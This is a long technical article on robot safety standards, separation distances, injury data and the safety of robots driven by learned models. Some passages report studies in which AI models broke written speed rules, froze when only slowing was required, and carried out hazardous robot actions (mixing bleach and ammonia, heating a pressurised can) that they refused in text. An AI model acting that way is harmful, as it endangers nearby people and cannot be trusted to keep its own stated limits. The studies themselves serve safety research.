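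A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered so that work can resume quickly, but the arm could move again if the controller failed. Monitoring the standstill is therefore important. For the same reason, nobody should rely on a protective stop alone when repairing a robot, because the motors may still have power and the robot looks the same either way.

Cutting the power can leave a person trapped by the arm. Both parts of ISO 10218 therefore deal with moving the robot without drive power, so that others can free them. In the heating plant, if the arm trapped a fitter's hand against the handwheel of valve 12, an emergency stop would end the squeezing motion but could leave the hand trapped. The fitter and anyone who comes to help need a way to release the brakes or open the gripper manually.

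### The separation distance

A fence is the simplest way to keep people away from a moving arm. Without one, the integrator can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops in time to avoid contact. The formula for the smallest permissible distance is in a normative annex to Part 2, so an integrator who claims compliance has to follow it.

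*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s the robot's braking time, and S_s its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensor registers it. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

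Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot brakes to a stop at a constant rate in 0.3 seconds, and the allowances total 0.20 metres.

| | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
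| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.09 m | 1.35 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the separation distance, because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second until the brakes engage. The person's travel is the largest part of that distance. Faster braking reduces the distance because the robot travels less while stopping and the person has less time to come closer.

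A watching supervisor cannot replace the sensor. If a very alert supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the button, the formula gives a minimum distance of 4.73 metres, which is larger than many robot cells.

The calculated distance is only as reliable as the speeds assumed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes that people in its small shared workspace approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. With the paper's other figures and constant deceleration, the distance is about 0.35 metres, but it would be 0.53 metres at an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second. A person reaching for a falling part can easily move a hand faster than 0.8 metres per second, so an integrator who wants to use that figure needs evidence that nobody in the cell will exceed it.

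### Slowing down before stopping

Many robot cells use a laser scanner with two fields. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the arrangement. The robot runs at full speed while the outer warning field is empty, slows in proportion as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.1 metres and the warning field at 2.1 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away.

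A more flexible system recalculates the permissible speed continuously. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual equation and tests it with a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the robot may move at about 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and 0.57 metres per second at 1 metre, and it must stop at 0.49 metres.

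This caution slows the robot's work. In a 15,000-second simulation (just over four hours), Parma and colleagues had a robot repeat a pick-and-place task while a recorded person moved nearby. Under the usual equation, the robot averaged 15% of its intended speed and finished 41 laps. A controller that predicted the person's path from measured acceleration and could steer the arm around the person finished 994 laps, but the arm strayed far from its planned path, which could surprise a worker or drive the arm into a shelf. A second version kept the arm within a narrow tube around its path and cut the average deviation by 63%.

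The comparison somewhat overstates the new controllers' advantage, because the baseline could only slow down, not steer away. The prediction also assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes. People stumble and change their minds, and Parma and colleagues rely on the 0.25 metre margin to cover such cases. Still, the lost output is itself a safety problem, because a manager whose robot completes 41 laps in four hours has a strong reason to shrink the protective field or switch it off.

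### Force and pressure limits

In some applications contact is unavoidable or even useful. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them. A robot arm can combine this with hand-guided control, in which a person leads the arm by a handle.

ISO 10218 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand between the gripper and a table. In transient contact, it pushes a body part that is free to move. The limits are generally higher for transient contact because it is brief.

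The standards limit both force and pressure, because a contact can be harmless by one measure and harmful by the other. A force of 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg sack, is a firm push when a padded arm applies it over 10 square centimetres. The edge of a metal sheet applying the same force over a tenth of a square centimetre produces a hundred times the pressure and can cut.

For a free body part, the force limit can be turned into a speed limit. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains the method, which treats the body part as a spring. The energy that the spring can absorb before the force exceeds the limit determines how fast the robot may be moving when it hits:

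v = F × √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k)

F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, m_r the effective mass of the robot's moving parts and m_h that of the body part. For example, if the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 30,000 newtons per metre and the upper arm has an effective mass of 3 kg, a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may move at up to 0.57 metres per second.

If a machine with the second patrol robot's mass of 150 kg hits the same upper arm, the permissible speed falls only to about 0.5 metres per second. The robot's extra mass makes little difference because the person's arm is light and moves out of the way. But if the person is standing against a wall, the arm cannot move and absorbs all the robot's energy. The permissible speed is then only 7 centimetres per second, about a twentieth of the robot's top speed, and the safe speed is lower still if the motors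 keep pushing after the impact. Heavy robots therefore need to avoid contact wherever they could trap someone, and force limits alone are much better suited to light robot arms.

The contact limits for each part of the body are in an informative annex to Part 2, as is the method for measuring contact in a finished cell. Informative annexes are guidance, so these limits have a weaker status than the separation formula. In practice, an integrator who exceeds them will still need a strong justification if an accident happens.

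### Driverless trucks and mobile robots

Other standards cover driving, which ISO 10218 leaves out. ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks, such as those that carry pallets through a warehouse. The trucks must detect people in their path and stop, and testers check this with objects that represent a leg and a person lying on the floor. The standard also divides a site into zones and restricts trucks more tightly where people have too little room to step aside.

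The US standard R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. It distinguishes a mobile base alone, a base with an attachment such as a conveyor, and a base that carries an arm. The heating company moved from the first type to the third when it added its arm. R15.08 complements R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218.

Suppose the patrol robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and then takes one second to brake from 1.5 metres per second. It travels 1.05 metres before it stops, so it can stop in time for a fitter who comes into view 3 metres ahead, but not for one who steps out from behind a pump 80 centimetres away. Even a better scanner can't detect someone through the pump, so the company has to limit the robot's speed near blind corners. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot stops within 20 centimetres with the same brakes.

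Mounting an arm on a mobile base creates a hazard that neither has alone, because their speeds can add. If the base drives at 1.5 metres per second while the gripper reaches forward at 1 metre per second, the gripper approaches a person at 2.5 metres per second. The heating company can avoid this with two interlocks, one that keeps the arm folded while the robot drives and one that locks the wheels while the arm moves. A warehouse robot that has to pick up boxes while driving would lose too much time this way, so its maker would have to assess the combined movement.

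### Deaths and injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the best US record of robot-related deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in those 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck or crushed the victim.

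Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Seventeen of those 24 reports describe the work, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne recounts similar cases from earlier investigations. One worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine began its next cycle. A driverless forklift restarted and crushed another worker who was removing debris from it.

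These cases show a limit of separation distances and contact limits, which protect people who share a space with a robot that is working normally. Many of the people killed had approached a robot because it was not working normally, and their work removed whatever had stopped it. For example, a robot stopped by a dirty sensor can start moving again when someone wipes the sensor clean.

Layne therefore recommends complete power shutdown and lockout during such work. In a lockout, the worker switches off the power and padlocks the switch so nobody else can turn it back on. Some faults show up only while the robot has power, and for those the worker needs reduced speed and an enabling device instead.

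Layne's total is probably too low. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions, some of them very short, for words such as "robot" and "driverless". The number of deaths stayed roughly constant while companies around the world installed far more robots each year, so the risk per robot may have fallen, but Layne did not calculate a rate.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, one of them for a death. About 85% involved only medical care or no more than seven days away from work. Six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half the total cost. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the safety standards of those years may have helped. The study can't show this because it doesn't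 include the number of robots in use or a comparison with other machines.

Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as involving "collaborative" applications, but they use the word broadly, and their data begin in 2001, long before arms built for shared work were common. The figure therefore does not show that such arms cause three quarters of robot injuries. The claims do show that cutting the power does not prevent every injury. The robot had no power in at least 19% of them, and about a fifth of all claims were for overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts.

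Stationary and mobile robots cause different kinds of severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 accidents that employers reported to the US workplace safety agency between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. The study calls for sensors that detect individual limbs, because a system designed to detect a whole person may miss a hand.

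The patrol robot with an arm could cause both kinds of injury, and the most dangerous moment may come when it has stopped. If it halts in a pump room because its scanner has fogged, a fitter may go in to wipe the glass. If the robot is set to restart when its scanner clears, it will start driving while the fitter is still kneeling in front of it. The restart interlock should prevent this, but the fitter should not have to rely on it. The robot needs a lockable power switch that the fitter can reach without standing in its path, and the supervisor's screen should show that the robot is locked out so that nobody tries to restart it.

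## Applying safety standards to robots run by learned models

The limits on speed, distance and force in ISO 10218 apply to a robot arm whatever program moves it. If a vision-language-action model replaces a hand-written program, the arm still needs its emergency stop, monitored standstill and separation distance, and the integrator can test them as before. The standards help much less when safety depends on what the model recognises or decides, such as whether a shape on the floor is a hose or a worker's leg. Functional safety requires evidence that dangerous failures are rare, and that evidence is very hard to collect for a learned model.

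### Three million hours without a failure

Performance level d, the default for a protective stop, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from years of data on identical relays. They have no such data for a new learned model, so the direct way to estimate its failure rate is to run it and count the failures.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a robot with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

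e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one failure per million hours, T is about three million hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot. If the robot fails once during that time, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

A fleet of 500 robots running continuously would accumulate 3 million hours in only about 250 days. But those hours are evidence of future safety only if later conditions are similar, and 250 days starting in March include hardly any of a heating plant's winter. Someone also has to notice the failures. If a robot fails to detect a fitter who happens to be standing outside its path, there is no accident and the failure doesn't appear in the log.

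A software update can invalidate the accumulated operating hours, because they are evidence about only one version of the model. In a conventional program, an engineer can often show that a change to route planning leaves the braking rule untouched. Retraining a learned model can change its response to any image, including images it used to handle correctly. If the maker updates the model every month, 500 robots log 365,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, those hours support only a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 122,000 hours, and the required rate is about eight times lower. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, raises the same problem for models that keep learning in service, because their behaviour gradually drifts from what the engineers tested.

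Robots that are reliable by ordinary measures fall far short of this level. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. If only one in a thousand of those mistakes were dangerous, the robot would make a dangerous mistake every ten days, which is about 4,000 times the rate allowed at level d.

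### A simple layer that can override the model

Engineers usually don't rely on the model for collision safety at all. They put a small, separate program between the model and the motors. This program passes on the model's proposed movement, reduces it or replaces it with a stop. It has only a few rules, so engineers can test each one at its limits, and they can calculate a failure rate for the hardware it runs on.

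In the patrol robot, this layer might repeat four steps ten times a second:

1. Measure the distance d to the nearest obstacle with a safety-rated scanner, and the robot's speed v with the wheel encoders.
2. Compute the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), where t is the reaction time and a the deceleration under braking.
3. Add a safety margin and compare the total with d.
4. If d is larger, pass on the model's command. Otherwise slow down or stop.

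At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 1.05 metres to stop. It travels 0.30 metres during its reaction time of 0.2 seconds, assuming this includes the wait for the next check, and 0.75 metres while braking. With a margin of half a metre, the layer requires 1.55 metres of free space. Suppose a fitter is kneeling in a corridor, and the model mistakes the fitter's jacket for pipe insulation and commands full speed. At one check the fitter is 1.60 metres away, so the layer allows the command. A tenth of a second later the distance is 1.45 metres, so the layer brakes, and the robot stops 55 centimetres short of the fitter even though the model never recognised a person.

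A control barrier function does the same job more smoothly. Perlo and colleagues list it among the established tools for formally verifying how a robot behaves. The engineer defines a reserve, h, that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. Here it is the distance beyond the half-metre margin, h = d − 0.5. The layer then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

In plain terms, the robot may use up its reserve, but the less it has left, the more slowly it must do so, and the reserve therefore never runs out. The constant α determines how late the robot may slow down. If the fitter stays still, the reserve shrinks at exactly the robot's speed, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α set to 1 per second, a model that keeps commanding full speed gets the following result:

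| Distance to the fitter | Highest speed allowed | Robot's actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s, as commanded |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s, as commanded |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The robot's brakes limit how large α can be. To follow this table, the robot must brake hardest at 2 metres, where it has to slow at α × v = 1.5 metres per second squared, the most its brakes can deliver. A larger α would let it approach faster but would then require harder braking than that.

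A person walking towards the robot also uses up the reserve. If the fitter approaches at 1 metre per second, every speed limit in the table falls by the same amount. Once the two are less than 1.5 metres apart, even a stationary robot fails the condition while the fitter keeps approaching. The layer controls only the robot, so all it can do then is stop the robot or move it back.

The guarantee also depends on the values engineers enter. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance rises from 1.05 to 1.80 metres, and the robot in the first example hits the fitter. Engineers therefore have to set the layer for the most slippery floor in the plant. The layer also needs its own sensors, since a fogged camera shared with the model would give both bad data. The model must not be able to change the layer's settings, much as the Machinery Regulation requires for machines that keep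 learning.

Language models are a poor substitute for such a layer. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether four models would follow five written rules for controlling a humanoid robot. One rule capped its speed at 30% when a person was within 1 metre, and another required it to stop when a person was within half a metre. Each model had ten sessions of 100 scripted commands with made-up sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When the researchers shortened the models' conversation history, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session, although its other behavioural problems became less frequent.

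Some models also made the opposite error, staying still when the rules only required them to move slowly. Only Gemini consistently reduced its speed to the permitted maximum. These were small models, already old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. But a few lines of ordinary code apply these five rules correctly every time, as long as the sensors work.

### Errors that stay within every limit

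The override layer has no information about a movement's purpose. A hospital robot that brings a patient the wrong medicine satisfies every rule if it moves slowly and keeps a proper distance. The valve robot also satisfies every rule if it misinterprets "check valve 21" as "shut valve 21".

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans a task and another moves the robot's arms. In long tasks such as packing a suitcase, 22% of sub-tasks failed: 9% because of wrong plans or instructions, 9% because of failed movements, and 4% because the system misjudged when a sub-task was finished. When a general-purpose model did the planning, 44.5% of sub-tasks failed. An override layer might catch some of the failed movements, but it could miss a wrong plan because a robot can carry one out without coming near anyone.

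Bajrami and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a program can check against measured values, from context-dependent ones such as "do not hand the tool blade-first". Designers can sometimes turn a context-dependent constraint into a hard one. The hospital robot could scan the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and unlock its tray only if they match. The valve robot could read the tag on the valve and turn it only if the number matches the one the supervisor approved. Each check covers one mistake that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the maker needs a person's approval or evidence about the model itself.

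### Standards for AI in safety functions

Established functional safety standards are little help with that evidence. According to TR 5469, they do not cover AI, and some forbid it in safety functions. The report covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function around a machine that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The patrol robot's override layer fits the second arrangement. A camera model that detects people and triggers the stop fits the first, and it is much harder to justify.

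TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect safety, and sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for the first class, the second also needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line probably belongs in the first class. A network trained only to detect people could belong in the second. A vision-language-action model that runs an entire robot seems to belong in the third for now.

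The underlying difficulty is that learned models lack a specification. Conventional safety software starts from a written description of what it must do, and testers check the program against it. In machine learning, data largely replace that description, and nobody can write down what every person looks like in steam. ISO/IEC also warns that repeated learning from common cases can steer a model away from rare but critical ones. For example, a patrol robot may pass through an empty corridor thousands of times for each time it finds a fitter lying on the floor.

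TR 5469 provides only information, but its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. BSI describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for the same three arrangements as TR 5469 and is meant for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A technical specification at that stage must still go to a ballot. Even after publication, it would not by itself give a robot maker a presumption of conformity under EU law.

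ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, addresses controllability, which is whether a person or another system can intervene in an AI system and take control of it. It directs designers to make the system's state observable, define how control is handed over, and plan for failed handovers. For example, if the supervisor takes over the arm while it is turning valve 12, the screen should show how far the valve has turned and whether the gripper is still closed. The specification covers AI in general and sets no time limits for robots. It also helps only when someone intervenes, unlike the override layer, which works even when nobody is watching.

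### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the maker to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a design or a number of test hours, but it includes long lists of topics the maker should consider in the argument. An independent assessor reviews the safety case.

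A safety case for the patrol robot might begin with the claim that the robot will not injure anyone in the plant by driving into them. Three further claims could support it:

- The scanner detects anyone in the robot's path. The evidence is a series of tests with dummies standing, kneeling and lying down, in clear air and in steam.
- The robot can stop in time. The evidence is brake tests on the wettest floor in the plant.
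- No command from the learned model can bypass the override layer. The evidence is a review of the wiring and code, and tests in which engineers deliberately send dangerous commands.

None of this depends on how well the model performs, so the maker can update the model without revising the argument. A claim that the robot will not close the wrong valve may depend on the model, in which case an update requires new tests. A good safety case therefore partly solves the update problem, because it shows which evidence is no longer valid.

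UL 4600 also calls for makers to keep checking their claims after the sale, using measurements known as safety performance indicators. For the patrol robot, a useful indicator would be how often the override layer brakes for a person the model overlooked. If that number rises from two a year to two a week, something has gone wrong with the model, even if nobody has been hurt.

The maker writes the safety case, which is a weakness because engineers who have spent years on a product tend to find the arguments for it convincing. Independent review helps, but the standard sets no universal figure for acceptable risk, so two competent assessors may disagree about the same robot. A safety case still suits learned models better than a bare failure rate does, because the maker has to state what the robot's safety depends on.

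### Why a humanoid cannot simply lose power

A wheeled robot stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid has to make constant small corrections to keep its balance. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that a humanoid collapses if someone cuts its power, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, roughly four times the energy of the first patrol robot at full speed.

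An emergency stop must end with the power off, but a humanoid first has to reach a position in which it can lose power safely. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, the robot moved to an upright stance with its arms in a default position, and operators could then attach a harness before switching it off. Where there is room, sitting down would be better, because a seated robot may not need power to stay upright.

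Moving into the safe position can cause harm, for instance if the robot lowers its arms onto a table or a nearby worker. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. They recorded 40 runs in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then replayed moments from these runs in simulation, triggered the stop at each one and noted whether the robot reached its final stance without falling or hitting anything. The risk was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Such a monitor can warn the operator, or stop the robot before it reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely.

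In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would have failed, but it also raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the moments when a stop would have succeeded. In a simulation where floor friction was higher and more varied, the share of unsafe moments it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because a robot that brakes hard on a grippy floor can tip over its own feet.

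The evidence doesn't support the claim by Sun, Pan and colleagues that a monitor of this type can meet SIL 2, a functional safety rating comparable to performance level d. They base the claim on the monitor's ability to recognise more than 99% of unsafe states, but that figure comes from simulation at the most cautious setting, at which the network also misjudged 38% of safe states. The result on the real robot was 94.1%. For a function that a machine needs often or continuously, SIL 2 also limits dangerous failures per hour, and the percentage of moments classified correctly in one task cannot show whether the monitor meets that limit. The monitor is a promising warning system, but it should not yet be treated as a certified safety function.

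### Humanoid standards at the end of 2026

The standard most likely to cover a walking robot in a factory is ISO 25785-1. It is for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Two other texts matter because a maker might look to them instead:

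| Text | Robots covered | Latest stage found in 2026 | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial mobile robots | Committee draft | Explosive atmospheres, nuclear sites |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Service robots | Final draft, awaiting formal approval | Industrial and medical uses |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft | Self-balancing robots, driverless trucks |

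The stages come from ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, its *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* and its entry for the third text. The exclusions for explosive and nuclear settings come from DIN. In September 2026, *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), a French news site's summary of a buyers' guide, reported that none of the five ISO texts the guide examined for humanoids and legged robots had been published. ISO had not announced a publication date for 25785-1.

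The same humanoid can fall under different standards depending on where it works. ISO 25785-1 would apply if it carries boxes in a warehouse, but its maker would look to ISO 13482 if it carries towels in a hotel. The wheeled patrol robot is also hard to place. ISO's vocabulary treats inspection as a service task, but the new service robot standard excludes industrial uses, so ISO 26058-1, the least advanced of the three, fits best.

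*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity. From January 2027, manufacturers selling humanoids in the EU will have to show how their robots meet the Machinery Regulation without a finished standard for walking robots. Buyers can reasonably ask to see tests of what happens when a robot loses power on a slope, on a wet floor, and while carrying a load.

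### Testing whether models recognise danger

No standard specifies how well a model must recognise danger, so researchers have built their own tests. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark, which compared models' judgements with people's on what a robot should do. The paper also tested "constitutions", written principles that the model receives as instructions. Automatically amending one constitution raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%, though the model still disagreed in about a fifth of cases.

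The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), draws on injury reports from US hospitals. The researchers used AI to turn the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and had people supply the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old puts a pill from a grandmother's pill case into his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity and whether a proposed action would help. A third part has 164 pairs of images and physical limits, such as a maximum load, and the model has to point to objects the robot can handle safely.

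| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge whether an action makes things safer or worse | 74% correct for the best models |
| Name the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | Models broke them in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

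Scores get worse as the tasks get closer to what a robot does. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were 40% and 27% less accurate, respectively, at recognising risks on video than in text. An error of 0.75 seconds also matters a great deal in a moving machine, since the patrol robot covers 1.1 metres in that time. The smaller, faster versions, the ones a robot could run on board, generally did worse than the large models. Google DeepMind used its own models to make the test and then scored them on it, so Gemini's lead on video needs independent confirmation.

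These models are more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it is clearly better than its predecessor at following safety instructions and noticing people, and that it halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. For the valve robot, asking for help may be the most useful of these.

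A model's answers to questions about danger are weak evidence of what it will do with a robot arm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five hazardous tasks. The tasks were to stab "the thing that's not the bread" (a baby doll), put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, drop a lithium power bank in water, and mix ammonia with bleach. The researchers used the same tasks throughout but changed how the models carried them out.

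| What the model did | Share of tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user's request for instructions in text | 73% |
| Wrote code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Directed the gripper of a simulated robot | 19% |
| Directed the gripper of a real robot (612 trials) | 18% |
| Set the joint angles of a real robot (252 trials) | 41% |

The last test included only three of the models, so its higher figure is not directly comparable with the others. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

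Some of the failures were perceptual. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. But perception cannot explain all of them, because the models did no better when the researchers told them what the objects were. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. The models agreed to heat the can in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of them, though the same models cite these dangers in text. The models also rarely reconsidered once they had started a task, and only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through.

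The study used a single wording for each task, and stabbing a doll harms nobody, so the exact percentages mean little outside these five scenes. But the drop from text to action is too large and too consistent for these limitations to explain. The heating company should therefore test the valve robot at a valve, because a model that can explain in a chat window why closing the outlet of a running boiler is dangerous may still close it.

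Another approach is to put checks between the planning model and the robot. *LEASH* (2026) adds a shared safety policy and three gates to an existing robot control program, and tests the result on 92 simulated tasks involving things like knives, lit candles and an open microwave. The test always grants permission when the planner requests it, but the permission cannot override a gate. This rule is also sensible for real plants, where a supervisor's approval of a valve closure should not switch off the check on the boiler pressure.

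### Whether AI should carry a safety function

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), a contributed article by Michael Bearman, takes the position stated in its title. The three-million-hour calculation strongly supports that position, as does the existence of a cheap alternative. A scanner and a few lines of code can reliably stop a wheeled robot, so a maker gains little by giving the job to a model whose failure rate nobody can establish. Even some model suppliers rule it out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official data sheet, tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Using a model to stop a humanoid when someone approaches may be a useful extra precaution, but under those terms the robot's safety cannot depend on it.

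The opposing argument is that simple safeguards can't handle some dangers. A scanner can't tell a cup of coffee from a cup of bleach. Bajrami and colleagues see such context-dependent dangers as the real reason to use language models for safety, with conventional monitors enforcing the hard limits. Sun, Pan and colleagues make a similar case for using AI in humanoids, because nobody can calculate exactly from which positions such a complex machine can stop safely. Refusing to use AI in these cases would leave the robot with no protection against the danger.

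Much of the disagreement disappears if the model can trigger a stop but never cancel one. Suppose the patrol robot's scanner misses one dangerous approach in 1,000, mostly people lying below its beam, and a camera model catches nine out of ten of the approaches the scanner misses. Together they miss one in 10,000. If the model is useless, the robot is still as safe as it was with the scanner alone. The maker doesn't need to prove a failure rate for the model, as long as it doesn't claim one and the scanner meets the required performance level by itself.

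This arrangement produces false alarms, and it works only where stopping is safe. A wheeled robot can nearly always stop safely, though it should avoid blocking an emergency exit. A humanoid on a staircase has no obviously safe way to stop, and a model that decides how it should stop is performing a safety function, whatever the maker calls it. Until someone can produce evidence that such a model is safe, keeping people away from the robot is the better protection. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can fall without hitting anyone if people stay at least 2 metres away, as long as it isn't walking or carrying something long when it falls.

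## Remote supervision of robot fleets

A robot that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely hurt anyone, but a person has to get it moving again. In a large fleet, that person usually works in a distant control room and helps many robots in turn. This works well as long as few robots need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused far more driverless taxis than usual to request help at the same time, and some waited at dark traffic lights until a person answered.

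### Monitoring, assistance and teleoperation

Distant staff do three kinds of work, and each needs a different communication link.

- Monitoring: a person watches the robot's position, status and alerts. This takes little data, and a delay of a second or two rarely matters. The link has to be reliable, though, because a silent robot may be a robot in trouble.
- Remote assistance: a person gives advice or confirmation while the robot keeps control of its own motion. For example, a taxi stuck behind a parked lorry sends pictures and a proposed path, and the assistant approves the path. The pictures must be clear, but a short delay is tolerable if the taxi checks its surroundings again before it moves.
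- Teleoperation: a person steers and brakes the robot directly. The link must carry live video one way and commands the other without a break, and every delay lengthens the stopping distance.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote supervision. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by his office, compares the companies' own figures for the delay in sending information one way. These figures exclude the time a person needs to think.

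| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

If someone drove a car remotely over a link like Motional's, the video would reach them 0.3 seconds late and their brake command would take another 0.08 seconds to reach the car. During that delay, the car would travel 5 metres at 30 miles per hour, or 1.7 metres at 10 miles per hour, not counting the driver's reaction time.

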